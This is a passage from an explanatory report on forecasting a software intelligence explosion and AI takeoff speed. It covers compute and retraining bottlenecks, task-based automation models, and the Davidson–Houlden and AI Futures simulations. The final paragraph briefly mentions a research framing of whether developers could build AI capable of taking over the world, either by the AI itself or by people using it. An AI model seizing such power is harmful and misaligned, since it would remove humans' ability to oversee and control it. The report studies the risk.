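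Finally, research could move to areas that need fewer large experiments, such as prompting and scaffolding, or even to AI that people or machines design explicitly instead of training. Davidson compares the standard formula to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link, but he thinks AI research has several alternative routes and needs only one of them to work. The routes that need few large experiments would still have to produce enough progress. Davidson and Houlden themselves suspect that gains from prompting and scaffolding might soon run out if the underlying model stays the same. Fine-tuning once needed little compute too, but it has been taking longer and becoming more important.

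Davidson gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute would rise at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. He expects the compute limit to matter little early on and much more once AI labour is 100,000 times the human contribution. If labour and compute have equal weights, his lower value of ρ (−0.2) gives 20 times the original research effort at that point, compared with 316 times if σ is 1. But when labour is 1,000 times its original level, research effort is already only 10 times the original, compared with 32 times if σ is 1, so the limit could noticeably slow an explosion from the beginning.

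### How long it takes to train a new model

Even with plenty of experiments, a better training algorithm does not improve the AI researchers until the company has trained a model with it. Training a leading model takes about three months, according to Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), another rough note by Davidson. But better prompts, new tools and methods that make an existing model run faster can help almost immediately.

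Eth and Davidson argue that training runs could get shorter as algorithms improve. Suppose a run takes two months and training efficiency then rises 30-fold. The company could use a factor of 3 to shorten the next run to 20 days and the remaining factor of 10 to train a more capable model. If every generation repeated this, the runs would last 60, 20, 6.7 and 2.2 days, and so on, and would total less than 90 days. But researchers would have to find another 30-fold gain in each shorter interval, and each new model would improve by less than if the company had kept its runs at two months.

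Companies would have good reason to accept this trade-off, since a model that took months to train would be out of date by the time it was finished. Eth and Davidson conclude that training time would probably delay an SIE rather than prevent it, but they leave open whether training runs can keep getting shorter while progress continues to accelerate.

In the first of Forethought's two estimates of the delay, software has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. To double the pace of the whole cycle, the company must also halve its training time, which uses up one more doubling of efficiency. It then needs six doublings instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. The proportional delay is greater when acceleration is fast. With m at 0.8 and β at 0.4, the pace doubles after 2.5 doublings of software, so the extra doubling makes acceleration take 40% longer.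 Forethought assumes that research stops while the model trains, which overstates the delay, and that a company can split the training efficiently across its chips, which may understate it.

The second estimate is a simulation in which AI takes over research suddenly, when software progress is already about ten times faster than today. The table shows how many months pass before the equations reach infinity.

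| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First training run of 100 days | First training run of 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

Retraining makes the explosion take two to three and a half times as long. Part of the delay occurs because only half of the compute in the simulation goes to research when there is retraining, which would roughly double the time by itself. This accounts for nearly all of the delay in the first two rows when the first run takes 30 days.

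The two estimates differ mainly because the first assumes that companies gradually shorten their training runs as progress speeds up, while the second starts with long runs. Davidson concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish within ten months if training still takes three months when full automation arrives. He considers an explosion that fast much more plausible if runs have already fallen to a month or less. Neither estimate includes large gains from methods that need no retraining, which could also speed up an explosion.

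The December 2025 version of the AI Futures Model applied software improvements without waiting for a new model to be trained. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project added a simulation of the leading model's training run. This change made very fast takeoffs less likely and slowed takeoff somewhat overall with both Kokotajlo's and Lifland's parameters.

Halstead suspects the model still omits other steps that must happen one after another. So in a quarter of his simulations, he sets a minimum of six months between an automated coder and AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This minimum would lengthen a two-month takeoff to six months but leave a nine-month takeoff unchanged.

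## Checking what happens while some research tasks still need humans

Most of the calculations so far start at full automation, as does the main analysis in the literature, according to Chan and colleagues. This keeps the mathematics simple, but a forecaster who waits for full automation could miss an acceleration that begins while people still do part of the work. There may also be no clear moment when full automation arrives, if AI does 95% and then 99% of the tasks while humans keep doing the rest for years.

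The standard equations start from AI that already does research as well as a human, and better software then lets the same chips supply more of this labour. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the result an "efficiency explosion" or "labour explosion". Ord considers it something of a lower bound on a real intelligence explosion, because AI systems could also make themselves more intelligent. But this holds only if AI can already do every part of the work. Otherwise, extra copies might add very little.

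Tadepalli therefore asks how fast AI has to take over research tasks for progress to accelerate. Researchers can try to measure the speed of automation now, which they can't do with full automation.

### Research as a set of tasks

In Jones's equation, research effort is a single number, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli's example is Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The equation implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than he does. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and the same objection applies to replacing a capable AI with many copies of a weaker one.

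His own model divides research into tasks, following a 2019 model of automation and economic growth by the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. Capability, f, is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is the output AI gets per unit of compute on those tasks. The human staff, L, and the stock of chips that run AI researchers are fixed, so efficiency determines the amount of AI labour, X, measured in human-researcher equivalents.

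The tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) below 1. Students who cannot do an essential task contribute nothing to it, however many of them there are, and the project can only partly make up for this by doing more of the other tasks. Even with unlimited AI labour, research output has a ceiling:

ceiling = L × (1 − f)^(−1/(1 − σ))

At the ceiling, all human researchers work on the tasks that AI cannot do. Output also cannot exceed L + X, the total labour. The table shows output as a multiple of what the human staff would achieve alone, using Tadepalli's main value for σ, 0.61.

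| Tasks AI can do | AI labour 10 times the human staff | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.3 | 5.8 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 11 | 207 | 363 | 366 |
| 99% | 11 | 959 | 92,000 | 134,000 |

If AI can do half the tasks, increasing its labour from ten times to a million times that of the human staff barely helps. Economists call this a Baumol effect, in which the part of the work that does not get more productive limits the whole. If AI labour is only ten times that of the human staff, raising the automated share of tasks from 90% to 99% does not help either, because the same AI labour is spread over more tasks.

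A company's starting position determines which limit it meets first. Chan and colleagues' estimate of 2 million to 200 million automated researchers is at least several hundred times the staff of a leading AI company. If AI labour is that plentiful, the share of tasks AI can do will limit progress at first. If AI labour were 1,000 times the human staff, going from 50% to 90% automation would raise output 36-fold without any gain in efficiency. Such rapid progress could not continue for long unless AI labour grew as well.

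### The two conditions

Tadepalli puts research output, R, into Jones's equation:

growth rate of A = k × R^λ × A^(−β)

where A is the level of AI technology. As A rises, efficiency grows as A^η and the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks as A^(−μ). (In this model η is an exponent, unlike in the AI Futures Model.)

1. The chip stock is fixed, so AI labour grows as A^η.
2. The ceiling set by human-only tasks grows as A^(μ/(1 − σ)).
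3. Output has to stay within both limits, so in the long run it grows as A^n, where n is the smaller of η and μ/(1 − σ).
4. The growth rate of A then varies as A^(λn − β), which rises only if λn is larger than β.

An SIE therefore requires two ratios to exceed 1:

efficiency returns = λη/β

capability returns = λμ/((1 − σ)β)

The efficiency returns are the familiar ratio r, because better software raises effective effort by the exponent m = λη. Gradual automation adds the second condition. A high value of one ratio cannot make up for a low value of the other.

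In this model, progress can accelerate without limit even though AI never does every task. Aghion and his co-authors had emphasised full automation as the condition for explosive growth, because any fixed set of human tasks would eventually hold the economy back. Here the set of human tasks keeps shrinking, so whether progress accelerates without limit depends on how fast the set shrinks.

For an example of each failure, suppose λ is 0.8 and β is 0.4. To keep the growth rate constant, research output must then rise by 41% each time technology doubles.

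Suppose AI becomes much more efficient at writing and debugging code but is slow to learn the remaining tasks, such as deciding which results to trust. With η at 1, AI labour doubles every time technology doubles, and the efficiency returns are 2. But with μ at 0.1, each doubling of technology shrinks the human-only share by only 7%. This raises the ceiling by 19%, far less than the required 41%, and the capability returns are 0.51. Once human tasks limit progress, each doubling of technology takes 14% longer than the last.

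Now suppose AI quickly learns to do almost everything but still needs a lot of compute to run. The human-only share halves with each doubling of technology, which gives capability returns of 5.1. If η is only 0.4, each doubling increases AI labour by 32%. That is again too little, and each doubling eventually takes 6% longer than the last. The company can automate nearly any task but has too few automated researchers. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to the population growth that sustains progress in Jones's theory, because only efficiency gains add AI researchers when the chip stock is fixed.

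### Measuring the two returns

Tadepalli estimates both ratios from growth rates, with the same kind of division as in the historical estimates of r:

efficiency returns = growth rate of efficiency ÷ growth rate of research input

capability returns = rate at which the human-only share shrinks ÷ ((1 − σ) × growth rate of research input)

He measures research input by the growth of staff at leading AI companies since the release of ChatGPT, about 1.24 doublings a year. He estimates that efficiency doubles 1.33 times a year, a weighted average of four estimates that differ by more than a factor of ten. Half the weight goes to the falling cost of running models that reach a fixed score on graduate-level science questions. The efficiency returns are 1.33/1.24, or 1.07, and would fall to the threshold if efficiency growth were only about 6% slower.

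The human-only share is harder to measure, because no public list shows which research tasks AI can do. Anthropic has sorted its own research work into 378 categories but publishes only totals. Tadepalli infers the share from METR's time horizon at 50% reliability. He assumes that AI can do all tasks that take a skilled human less time than this horizon, and none that take longer.

He also needs to know how working time is divided between short and long tasks. He estimates this from 96 tasks in METR's test suite that people had completed under timed conditions, weighting each task by its length. Above four hours he fits a Pareto tail, in which the share of working time spent on tasks longer than T falls as a fixed power of T. The power, called the tail index, is 1.31, so each doubling of the horizon automates 1 − 2^(−1.31), or 60%, of the remaining work.

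In METR's sample, tasks longer than four hours take up 74% of working time. According to the fitted curve, humans would still do 74% of the work if an AI had a four-hour horizon, 30% if it had an eight-hour horizon, and 12% if it had a 16-hour horizon. The curve fits only roughly at eight hours, since tasks longer than that take up 37% of working time in the sample.

The capability returns follow in five steps.

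1. Since 2023 the time horizon has doubled every 131 days, or 2.78 times a year.
2. About 46% of this growth came from better software and the rest from more training compute. With hardware fixed, only the software part would continue, or 1.27 doublings a year.
3. Multiplying by the tail index, the human-only share halves 1.67 times a year.
4. Dividing by 1 − σ, which is 0.39, the ceiling on research output doubles 4.28 times a year.
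5. Dividing by the 1.24 doublings of research input gives capability returns of 3.45.

### How often both conditions hold

To allow for uncertainty, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the six inputs.

| | Main estimate | 95% interval | Simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
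| Smaller of the two | 1.07 | 0.44 to 2.21 | 49% |

Both conditions hold in 49% of the simulations, and those are the ones with an SIE. Only the capability condition holds in 37%, only the efficiency condition holds in 7%, and neither holds in 7%. Tadepalli warns against reading 49% as the probability of an SIE, because he chose the input ranges to cover the published evidence.

If AI eventually took over every task, an SIE would require only the efficiency condition. That condition holds in 56% of the simulations, close to Davidson and Houlden's 58% for the same kind of test. So in this model, assuming full automation makes an SIE only slightly more likely.

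Learning the exact rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an SIE occurs, while learning all five other inputs would remove 24%. The rest depends on how the inputs combine. An SIE occurs in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth. The growth of the time horizon accounts for almost none of the uncertainty. Even if the time horizon doubled every 196 days, METR's slower trend since 2019, the capability returns would be 2.3. On this model, a record time horizon should hardly change a forecaster's view of whether an SIE is possible, but a reliable measurement of how fast AI is getting cheaper to run could change it a great deal.

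The efficiency returns also depend on what counts as research input. They fall to 0.8 if the input includes growth in experiment compute, and rise to 4.4 if the input is research and engineering staff across the whole sector, which grows by only about 23% a year.

### Testing the assumptions

Assuming constant exponents implies that every task can eventually be automated. If AI could never do the last 2% of research work, research output could still reach about 23,000 times the human level with σ at 0.61. The limit would be 50 times if tasks could not substitute for one another at all (σ = 0). Nobody has estimated σ for AI research tasks. Tadepalli takes the value 0.61 from Epoch's GATE model and varies σ between 0 and 0.83.

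The model still treats quality and quantity as interchangeable within each task. Enough mediocre experiment designs can equal one excellent design, so the objection about Radford and the students still applies to individual tasks. Tadepalli accepts this but finds the assumption easier to defend for a single task than for research as a whole. An AI that chose research directions better than any human would count only as more efficient at that task, so the model leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman research taste.

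The Pareto tail is estimated from very little data. Only 15 of the 96 tasks took people more than four hours, and the longest took 18.5 hours, whereas some research projects last for months. The estimated tail index also rises with the cutoff, from 0.52 for tasks over one hour to 0.73 for tasks over two hours and 1.31 for tasks over four. If task lengths followed a Pareto curve throughout, the choice of cutoff would not matter. A separate study of open-source programmers gives an index of 1.87, but its organisers had asked for jobs of no more than two hours, so long tasks were rare. The table shows how the capability returns depend on the tail index and σ.

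| Tail index | σ = 0 | σ = 0.61 | σ = 0.83 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| 1.31 | 1.3 | 3.4 | 7.9 |
| 1.87 | 1.9 | 4.9 | 11.3 |

With σ at 0.61, the capability condition fails only if the tail index is below 0.38, meaning that each doubling of the horizon automates less than 23% of the remaining work. The condition is therefore fairly robust to errors in the fit. It is less robust to the possibility that task length is a poor guide to what AI can do. METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring. Deciding whether a surprising result is a bug may take a researcher ten minutes, but people might still have to do it after AI can write software for days without help.

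Finally, the model uses compute only to run AI researchers, not experiments, so the bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu analyse cannot arise. A real company would have to divide its chips between running AI researchers, testing their ideas and training new models. Including the compute that experiments need would add a third possible limit and could only reduce the 49%, whereas including superhuman taste could increase it.

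### Other models of gradual automation

*When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?* (Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, 2026) also examines how the speed of automation affects growth. It treats AI as one sector in an economy whose sectors help one another improve, and includes research on both hardware and software. According to Chan and colleagues, the paper finds that automating both kinds of research fast enough could in principle trigger an intelligence explosion, even if some tasks remained hard to automate.

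This agrees with Tadepalli's finding that tasks that still need humans need not prevent an explosion, but it is weaker evidence for an SIE because better chips would also increase the supply of AI labour. Progress could therefore accelerate even if software efficiency improved too slowly to cause the acceleration by itself. Chan and colleagues add that there are no data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they would slow progress.

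The simpler model that Kwa published at METR in February 2026 also leaves some work to humans at every stage. It has 8 parameters, most of them set by educated guesses, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. Tasks cannot substitute for one another (σ is in effect zero), so when AI does a share f of the tasks, it speeds up research labour by a factor of 1/(1 − f), as in Amdahl's law. That factor is 2 when AI does half the tasks, 10 at 90% and 100 at 99%. The automated share follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows, approaching 100% without reaching it. It starts between 25% and 50% in January 2026 and passes 99% in 2032 in the median simulation. By 2035, software efficiency has improved at least a thousandfold in most simulations.

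Kwa deliberately excluded the possibility that progress accelerates by itself. With compute fixed, his equations allow acceleration only if the exponent on labour times the speed of automation exceeds the difficulty exponent (β). Within his ranges, that product is at most 0.23 and β is at least 0.3, so Tadepalli's capability condition fails in every simulation. The large gains still occur because the supply of chips keeps growing while AI takes over more of the work.

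The two models differ partly in how fast automation proceeds. In Kwa's model, each doubling of effective compute eventually automates 15% to 37% of the remaining work, while the figures behind Tadepalli's calibration imply about 47%. Even at 47%, progress in Kwa's model could accelerate only if his other parameters were at the extreme edge of their ranges. The models differ more in how they treat compute. Kwa gives labour only 12% to 35% of the combined weight of labour and compute, whereas Tadepalli leaves experiment compute out. Kwa finds that this weight has little effect on the date of 99% automation, because labour and compute both grow quickly in his simulations. But if the chip stock were fixed, the weight could determine whether progress accelerated at all.

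## Turning the estimate into a probability of fast takeoff

The ratio r determines whether software progress speeds up after full automation. To estimate the chance of reaching superintelligence within a year, a forecaster also needs to know how fast progress is at the start, how much software can improve before it reaches its limits, and how many chips the company adds during that year. Davidson and Houlden estimate the first two and hold hardware fixed. The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model includes hardware growth, which affects its forecast a good deal.

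Davidson and Houlden start their simulation with AI that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. This multiplies the cognitive labour available for research by 900. They need a precise starting point because an AI that replaced each researcher with one slightly better system would also count as full automation but would barely speed up research. They consider their starting point closest to the superhuman coder in the *AI 2027* model.

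### The initial speed-up

Several rough methods suggest how much faster software would improve once this labour became available.

| Method | Speed-up in software progress |
|---|---|
| Five AI researchers guess the total effect | 10 times |
| The same researchers guess the effect of each source of speed-up | 28 times |
| Researchers guess how much a loss of compute would slow them down | 21 times |
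| *AI 2027* analysis of a superhuman coder | 5 times |
| Simple economic model | 15 times |

The five researchers' guesses about overall AI progress ranged from 2 to 20 times, with a geometric mean of 5. Davidson and Houlden double the survey figures because they attribute half of recent progress to software and half to compute, and compute stays fixed in their scenario.

The estimate has a median of 8 and a range of 2 to 32. The median is lower than most of the results from the five methods because less capable AI would already have sped up research and found many of the easy improvements. The size of this reduction is a judgement, and three of the methods rely on what researchers imagine would happen in a situation none of them has experienced.

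### The distance to the limits of software

No algorithm could make a pocket calculator think like a top scientist, so software efficiency must have a limit. Davidson and Houlden estimate how far away that limit is in two steps, using human learning as an intermediate point.

A person's brain performs roughly 10^24 operations in a lifetime of learning. If the first AI to automate research takes 10^28 operations to train, it learns 10,000 times less efficiently than a person. To allow for uncertainty, the paper uses a range of 100 to a million times. It then lists ways in which an ideal learner could improve on the brain.

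| Improvement on human learning | Estimated gain |
|---|---|
| Far more training data for a network the size of a brain | 10 to 100,000 times |
| More of the data relevant to the task | 3 to 10 times |
| Better data | 3 to 300 times |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
| Combining the advantages of the most able people | 3 to 10 times |
| Better learning algorithms | 3 to 30 times |
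| Direct communication between copies | 3 to 10 times |

The low estimates multiply to about 4 factors of ten and the high ones to 14. Davidson and Houlden lower the upper figure to 10 because it seems extreme and some of the gains may overlap. Adding the 2 to 6 factors of ten between the first such AI and human learning gives a total of 6 to 16. Effective training compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so the total corresponds to 6 to 16 years of AI progress at that rate.

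Even the low end would be far beyond any improvement on record. Epoch AI found that the compute needed to match GPT-2 fell about a hundredfold in three years, and found no gain much larger than that over any period. However, that measures how much less compute developers need to reproduce an old result, while Davidson and Houlden want to know how much more capable a model could become with the same compute. There may be more room for that kind of improvement.

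### The simulation's results

Davidson and Houlden sample the initial speed-up, the distance to the limits, r, and the feedback exponent (m) from their ranges, then calculate how software improves. They report the results in years of overall AI progress at the recent pace. They assume that software has been doubling every three months and accounts for half of overall progress, so one year of overall progress equals eight doublings of software. Software must therefore double 24 times in one year to produce three years of overall progress.

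| Amount of progress | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

Davidson and Houlden round the yearly figures to 60% and 20% and advise against trusting more than one digit. They conclude that progress averaged over a year could easily be three times faster than now, and might be ten times faster, but would not be 30 times faster without a major change in how AI works.

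These probabilities are for a certain amount of progress, not for superintelligence. For comparison, it took about three years to go from GPT-2 to ChatGPT, and another three to reach OpenAI's reasoning model o3. Davidson and Houlden also cite an estimate by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt of what six years of progress, or a millionfold increase in effective compute, would produce. A company that began with 30,000 AI researchers at the level of top experts might end up with 30 million. Each would think four times faster and outperform the best human expert by about three times the gap between that expert and a median one. The AI Futures Project sets its threshold for superintelligence at twice the equivalent gap. On this very rough conversion, a fast takeoff would need between three and ten years of progress, and its probability would be between 20% and 60%.

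To see how much each input contributes, one can run Davidson and Houlden's equations with their central values (a speed-up of 8, an r of 1.2, an m of 0.3 and a distance of 11 years) and then change one input at a time.

| Change to the central values | Years of progress in the first year |
|---|---|
| None | 4.4 |
| Speed-up of 2 | 1.1 |
| Speed-up of 32 | 6.7 |
| r of 0.6 | 1.5 |
| r of 2.4 | 10.3 |
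| Limits 6 years away | 3.4 |
| Limits 16 years away | 5.2 |

With the central values, acceleration has only a small effect. If software kept improving at a constant eight times its recent pace, it would produce 4.0 years of progress, not much less than the 4.4 years with acceleration. Progress accelerates at first, and after five months it is almost 11 times faster than before automation. By then r has fallen to 1, because the equations lower it as software approaches its limits, and progress slows for the rest of the year. With r at 2.4, by contrast, ten years of progress take less than six months.

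The 60% figure therefore depends heavily on the initial speed-up. A constant sixfold speed-up would be enough for three years of progress in one year, and the range of 2 to 32 gives a 60% chance of at least that much. Ignoring r and assuming a constant pace would have given almost the same probability. But with the central value of r, even an initial speed-up of 32 isn't enough for ten years of progress in one year.

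Davidson and Houlden also ran two variations. Allowing for the time needed to train new models barely changed the results. Starting with today's AI and moving gradually to full automation raised the chance of ten years of progress in one year to 32%, while the chance of three years of progress in one year stayed close to 60%. The gradual version uses a median r of 1.7 and limits that are three orders of magnitude further away, because it begins before anyone has found the easy improvements. Davidson thinks these more favourable values explain the increase, and says a gradual start would slow takeoff if the values stayed the same.

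### Whether the guesses can support the percentages

One reader objected that the paper's Monte Carlo simulation and detailed tables make its inputs look far better known than they are. For example, the paper puts the possible gain from better learning algorithms at 3 to 30 times, but the reader saw no reason it couldn't be 300 or three million times, since known physical limits hardly constrain it. The reader worried that busy people would remember the percentages but forget that they rest on guesses.

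Davidson agreed that this item was especially ungrounded, because it covers every improvement not listed elsewhere. He said it would be fair to use a wider range, which would make very dramatic explosions more likely. But he defended the model, which is only four lines of code. Writing it down lets other people plug in their own guesses and see the results, and he thought dropping the simulation would have made the predictions worse.

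Another reader pointed out that the high estimates multiplied to more than the paper had originally stated, so Davidson tested how much the limits affect the results by raising the upper bound on improvement beyond the brain from 10 orders of magnitude to 16. The chance of three years' progress in one year hardly changed. The chance of ten years' progress rose from roughly 15% to about 25%, and the chance of fifteen years' progress in four months rose from almost zero to about 10%.

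So the 60% depends little on the most speculative input, though it still depends on researchers' guesses about the initial speed-up. The objection weakens the 20% more, because a different and equally defensible guess about the limits would raise it by half.

### The takeoff model behind AI 2027

In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland explained the AI Futures Project's earlier model. The group chose four milestones and estimated how long the current human staff would take to get from each one to the next without AI or extra chips. It then estimated how much AI would speed up research at each milestone and simulated the time between milestones.

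*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl’s Law* lists the speed-up at each milestone.

| Milestone | Speed-up over human researchers |
|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 times |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 times |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 times |
| Superintelligence | 2,000 times |

In this model, a superhuman AI researcher had to be as good as the best human researchers, and also much faster and more numerous than human researchers. This made it a more demanding milestone than the one of the same name in the December 2025 model.

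AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* gave a 15% chance that a superhuman coder would already be a superhuman AI researcher. If it wasn't, the forecast estimated that humans working without AI would need a median of four years to get from one to the other, with an 80% interval of 1.5 to 10 years. Four years of work would take 9.6 months at five times the human pace and 1.9 months at 25 times. If the speed-up grew exponentially from five to 25 times as the work progressed, the work would take about 4.8 months.

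The median total human-only time to reach superintelligence was well over a century, which is compatible with a fast takeoff because the later speed-ups are so large. At 250 times the human pace, a century of research takes less than five months. But the result depends on dividing one very large guess by another. Lifland considers the human-only times the method's biggest weakness, since it is hard even to know how to ask people about them. Kokotajlo had ideas about some of the times, and Lifland extrapolated from those to other milestones.

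The AI Futures Project's model did contain an r, but the group obtained it indirectly. It worked out the r implied by the human-only time for the first gap, then used that r to help estimate later gaps. A guess about one stage of research therefore also determined how strongly progress accelerated through later stages. The group describes this method as crude. It used an r of 2.77 at one point in the model and 1.56 at another, which correspond to doubling ratios (b) of 0.64 and 0.78. As a single figure for comparison, it uses a b of about 0.7, which corresponds to an r slightly above 2.

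### Why the December 2025 model was less aggressive

The new model has a median b of about 1.2, so research taste alone does not sustain acceleration. Only 17% of its simulations have a b below 0.7, the earlier model's median.

The AI Futures Project concludes that the lower result comes mostly from how quickly AI taste improves, which was only implicit in the earlier model. Its new value for β does not explain the lower result, and it had already estimated the gap in taste between top and median researchers for the earlier model.

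For b to be 0.7 with the median β, AI taste would have to improve 2.6 times as much with each doubling of effective compute as it does under the December median. AI would then need about 7.5 times as much effective compute to go from the median researcher's taste to the best researcher's, compared with 200 times in the December model. A forecaster who finds 200 times too pessimistic has reason to move back towards the *AI 2027* forecast. P-Zero's evaluation later showed that measurements of taste can change this input substantially.

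Yet the new model forecasts a faster takeoff than its values of b suggest. Takeoff is faster for any given b because, in this model, the company keeps adding chips and better coding also contributes something. The model gives a 38% chance that going from a superhuman coder to superintelligence would take no longer than the earlier model's median, which is more than twice the share of simulations with an equally aggressive b. (The share of simulations in which taste alone sustains acceleration is also 38%, but this is a coincidence.)

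The new model, which includes hardware growth, also gives lower probabilities than the earlier model to both very fast and very slow takeoffs. In the earlier model, hardware was fixed, so progress either accelerated and led to a short takeoff, or slowed down and superintelligence could take a very long time. With growing hardware, a company can still reach superintelligence after the software loop has failed to sustain itself. A brief investigation by the AI Futures Project pointed to hardware as the main reason for the change in probabilities, but the project has not examined the cause in depth.

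The equations show why a software loop just below the threshold can still have a large effect. With the December medians of m = 0.248 and β = 0.315, suppose that training compute keeps doubling at a steady rate. Software progress settles at a constant pace when research effort grows just fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty:

m × (doublings of compute + doublings of software) = β × doublings of software

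Solving for each doubling of compute gives 0.248/(0.315 − 0.248), or 3.7 doublings of software in the long run, even before counting the extra experiments that the new chips make possible. If m were half as large, the result would be only 0.65 doublings. In both cases the feedback is too weak to accelerate progress by itself, but with the December medians it greatly amplifies the effect of new chips.

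### Putting the frameworks on one scale

The table uses the formula for b to roughly compare the three approaches, assuming that the first doubling of uplift takes six months in each case. The durations come from simple arithmetic, and neither group has published them as forecasts.

| Basis for the estimate | r | b | Six doublings | Nine doublings | First doubling needed to fit six into a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
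| Research taste, December 2025 | 0.79 | 1.21 | 60 months | 128 months | 1.2 months |
| Past software progress | 1.2 | 0.89 | 27 months | 36 months | 2.6 months |
| *AI 2027* | About 2 | 0.70 | 18 months | 19 months | 4.1 months |

Six doublings multiply uplift by 64. The rise from 5 to 2,000 in the *AI 2027* model is a 400-fold increase, which takes between eight and nine doublings. The last few doublings add almost nothing to the total time if r is well above 1, but they can more than double it if r is below 1. A forecaster who expects r to be low therefore needs a much better estimate of how many doublings away superintelligence is.

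None of the three values of r leads to six doublings within a year if the first takes six months. If the first took two months, all six would take 20, 9 and 6 months respectively, and only the taste estimate would give a total of more than a year. So two forecasters could agree on r but disagree about fast takeoff because they expect different initial speeds.

The three values of r have different units. The taste estimate uses the value of each experiment, Davidson and Houlden use parallel workers, and *AI 2027* uses human research time. The table also holds r constant, while Davidson and Houlden expect it to fall. Their simulation counts doublings of software instead of uplift, and with their central values the second doubling takes only about 3% less time than the first.

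Davidson and Houlden's rough calculation gives about a 20% chance of a takeoff at least as fast as the *AI 2027* median. The December 2025 model gives 38%, even though its central r is lower. Hardware growth probably explains part of the gap, since Davidson and Houlden exclude it. The two calculations also start from slightly different systems, so the gap is only a rough guide to how much the two groups disagree.

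### From the model's output to a forecast

With Lifland's parameters, the December 2025 model gave a 26% chance of going from an automated coder to superintelligence in less than a year and a 43% chance in less than three years. His own forecasts, which also allow for factors outside the model, were 30% and 60%.

He had two main reasons for expecting a faster takeoff than the model predicted. First, AI could automate chip design, chip production and much of the wider economy, none of which the model includes. Second, companies with abundant AI labour could shift to research that needs fewer experiments. The first reason affects the chance of a takeoff within three years more than within one, because new chip factories take a long time to build. It matters especially when software progress cannot accelerate by itself.

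Lifland also thinks that unknown mistakes in the model are more likely to make it too fast than too slow. This is partly why he lengthened his forecast for when an automated coder will arrive, but for takeoff he thought the arguments for going faster were stronger. His 17-point increase for three years is therefore a judgement about effects that nobody has modelled in this framework, and it is much larger than his adjustment for one year.

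In the AXRP interview, he put his median time from automated coder to superintelligence at two years, and his 80th percentile at about ten years or a little more. He also warned against calculating the length of takeoff by subtracting median dates. His median dates for an automated coder and for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks were about three years apart, but his median for the time between them was only 1.25 years. Both dates have a long tail of late possibilities, and subtracting their medians need not give the median time between them.

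Kokotajlo likewise started from the model's results with his own parameters and moved some probability from slower takeoffs to faster ones. But he trusts the model less for takeoff than for the arrival of an automated coder. In December 2025, he wrote that disputes over how to model takeoff mattered more than evidence about particular parameters. He wanted to further examine the research steps that have to happen in sequence and whether the conditions for a software explosion were right.

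One such dispute is over whether an early takeoff is more likely to be fast. In the December model, 35% of the simulations that reach a superhuman coder in 2027 have a b below the *AI 2027* median, about twice the share among all simulations. This is partly because the developers assumed that coding and research taste tend to improve quickly together. Kokotajlo is not sure the link is real, because if automation arrives late, companies will have accumulated far more chips, and the first methods to succeed may use them inefficiently. That would leave plenty of room for rapid improvement, so a late takeoff could be extremely fast.

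If takeoff speed is linked to when automation arrives, a forecaster who learns something new about the arrival date should also update their estimate of takeoff speed. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his by a similar amount.

In the AI Futures Project's August 2026 update, the new allowance for training time and Lifland's higher values for research taste have opposite effects on the modeled takeoff speed. Lifland and Kokotajlo again expected a faster takeoff than the model projected. Lifland mainly cited the automation of hardware and the wider economy.

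Halstead similarly limited how long a takeoff could last. For each simulation, he chose at random between no maximum and a maximum of ten, five or two years, measured from an automated coder to AI that matches top experts. He believes that automating hardware research would make takeoffs longer than five years quite unlikely. He also set a six-month minimum for some of the simulations, and together these limits made very short and very long takeoffs less common. These adjustments are direct judgements about the answer, and they change the forecast without changing r.

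The group also clarified that its forecasts assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Some of the forecasters had assumed this earlier, but their supporting documents implied that the forecasts allowed for government intervention and other non-technical delays. To estimate the probability that a fast takeoff happens, a forecaster must therefore reduce the August estimates to allow for laws, agreements or voluntary pauses.

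### Fast takeoff with and without a software explosion

A fast takeoff can happen even if software progress is slowing down, and accelerating progress may still be too slow to produce one. Davidson and Houlden's equations illustrate both points. Suppose one company has an r of 0.9 and automation initially speeds up its research 32-fold. It makes 4.3 years of progress in the first year, although its software progress slows down from the start. Another company has an r of 1.5 but an initial speed-up of only 2-fold. Its software progress accelerates throughout the year, but it makes just 1.3 years of progress in that time.

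Greenblatt and Mallen therefore suggest that forecasters should often ask more directly about the outcome they fear. They would ask whether leading developers could build AI capable of taking over the world before using AI to massively increase the production of computing power. They define a massive increase as more than ten times the existing trend, which already includes growing investment and better chips. Either the AI itself or people using it could carry out the takeover.

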